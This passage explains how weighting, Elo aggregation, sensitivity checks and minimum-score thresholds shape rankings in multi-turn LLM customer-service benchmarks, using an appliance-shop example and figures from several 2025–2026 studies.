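Efficiency, which rewards using few tool calls and turns, could move the total more than correctness, even though correctness has the largest weight. Consistency has the same weight as efficiency but about a third of its effect on the total. GPT-5.4-mini came first with a total of 0.817, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 0.809. If efficiency were dropped and the other weights scaled up to add to 1, Opus would lead by 0.860 to 0.847.

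Gholami and colleagues also had a judge decide whether the assistant had fully met each request, but left this result out of the total. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 56.3% of requests, the second-lowest rate, while Opus had the highest, at 69.6%. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between the weighted total and task success was only 0.23. A company that chose its assistant by the total would have picked one that answered efficiently but often didn't fully meet the customer's request. The success scores are flawed too, because the judge didn't see evidence from earlier requests in the same conversation, but they agreed with people's judgments better than the quality scores did.

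Rescaling scores to the same spread would bring each quality's real influence closer to its stated weight, but it would also magnify trivial differences when all the models are nearly equal. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats each benchmark as a series of matches between models and calculates Elo ratings, as in chess, instead of using raw scores. This solves the problem of different scales, but a model that wins by a tenth of a point gets the same credit as one that wins by thirty points.

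Whatever method designers choose, they can test how much the ranking depends on it. *StoreBench* (2026), which has models run a simulated shop, recalculated its ranking of seven models with two other sets of weights, and only one neighbouring pair in the middle changed places. *FinTrace* (2026) ranked 13 models and left out each of its nine measures in turn. The lowest rank correlation with the original order was 0.974, which means that at most one of the 78 pairs of models switched each time. These rankings are much less sensitive to weights than the leaderboard that Sha and Zhao studied, so designers can use the check to reassure readers as well as warn them.

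### Minimum scores and separate results

If the appliance shop can't accept frequent contradictions about delivery dates, it needs a minimum score that high scores on other dimensions can't offset, like the gates in Hy-MultiTurn.

Choosing the minimum is difficult. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that a designer can measure a quality perfectly and still make the wrong decision if the minimum doesn't match the consequences of a mistake. Chance also affects whether a model passes when its true rate is close to the minimum. Suppose the shop requires 95% of chats to be free of contradictions. A model whose true rate is 94% would pass about a third of the time in a test of 200 chats, but only about 3% of the time in a test of 2,000. If the extra chats cost too much, the designer can set a higher minimum for the smaller test, but this will also fail more models that are good enough.

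Reporting each score separately avoids the need for weights or thresholds. It also shows differences that an overall score hides. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) looked at pairs of models whose overall scores in English were within 5 points of each other. The typical pair differed by 1.24 points overall but by about 5 points when compared skill by skill. Two models that look interchangeable in a ranking may therefore suit different users. But people still have to choose one model, and many will work out their own average or look only at the results they like. Developers can also advertise whichever score is highest.

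The shop would do best to set a minimum score for contradictions about delivery, prices and returns, where a mistake costs customers money. It would then report the results for rewording and customers' requirements separately for the models that pass. If the managers still want a single ranking, the designer can add one, state its weights and show which models change places under other reasonable weights.
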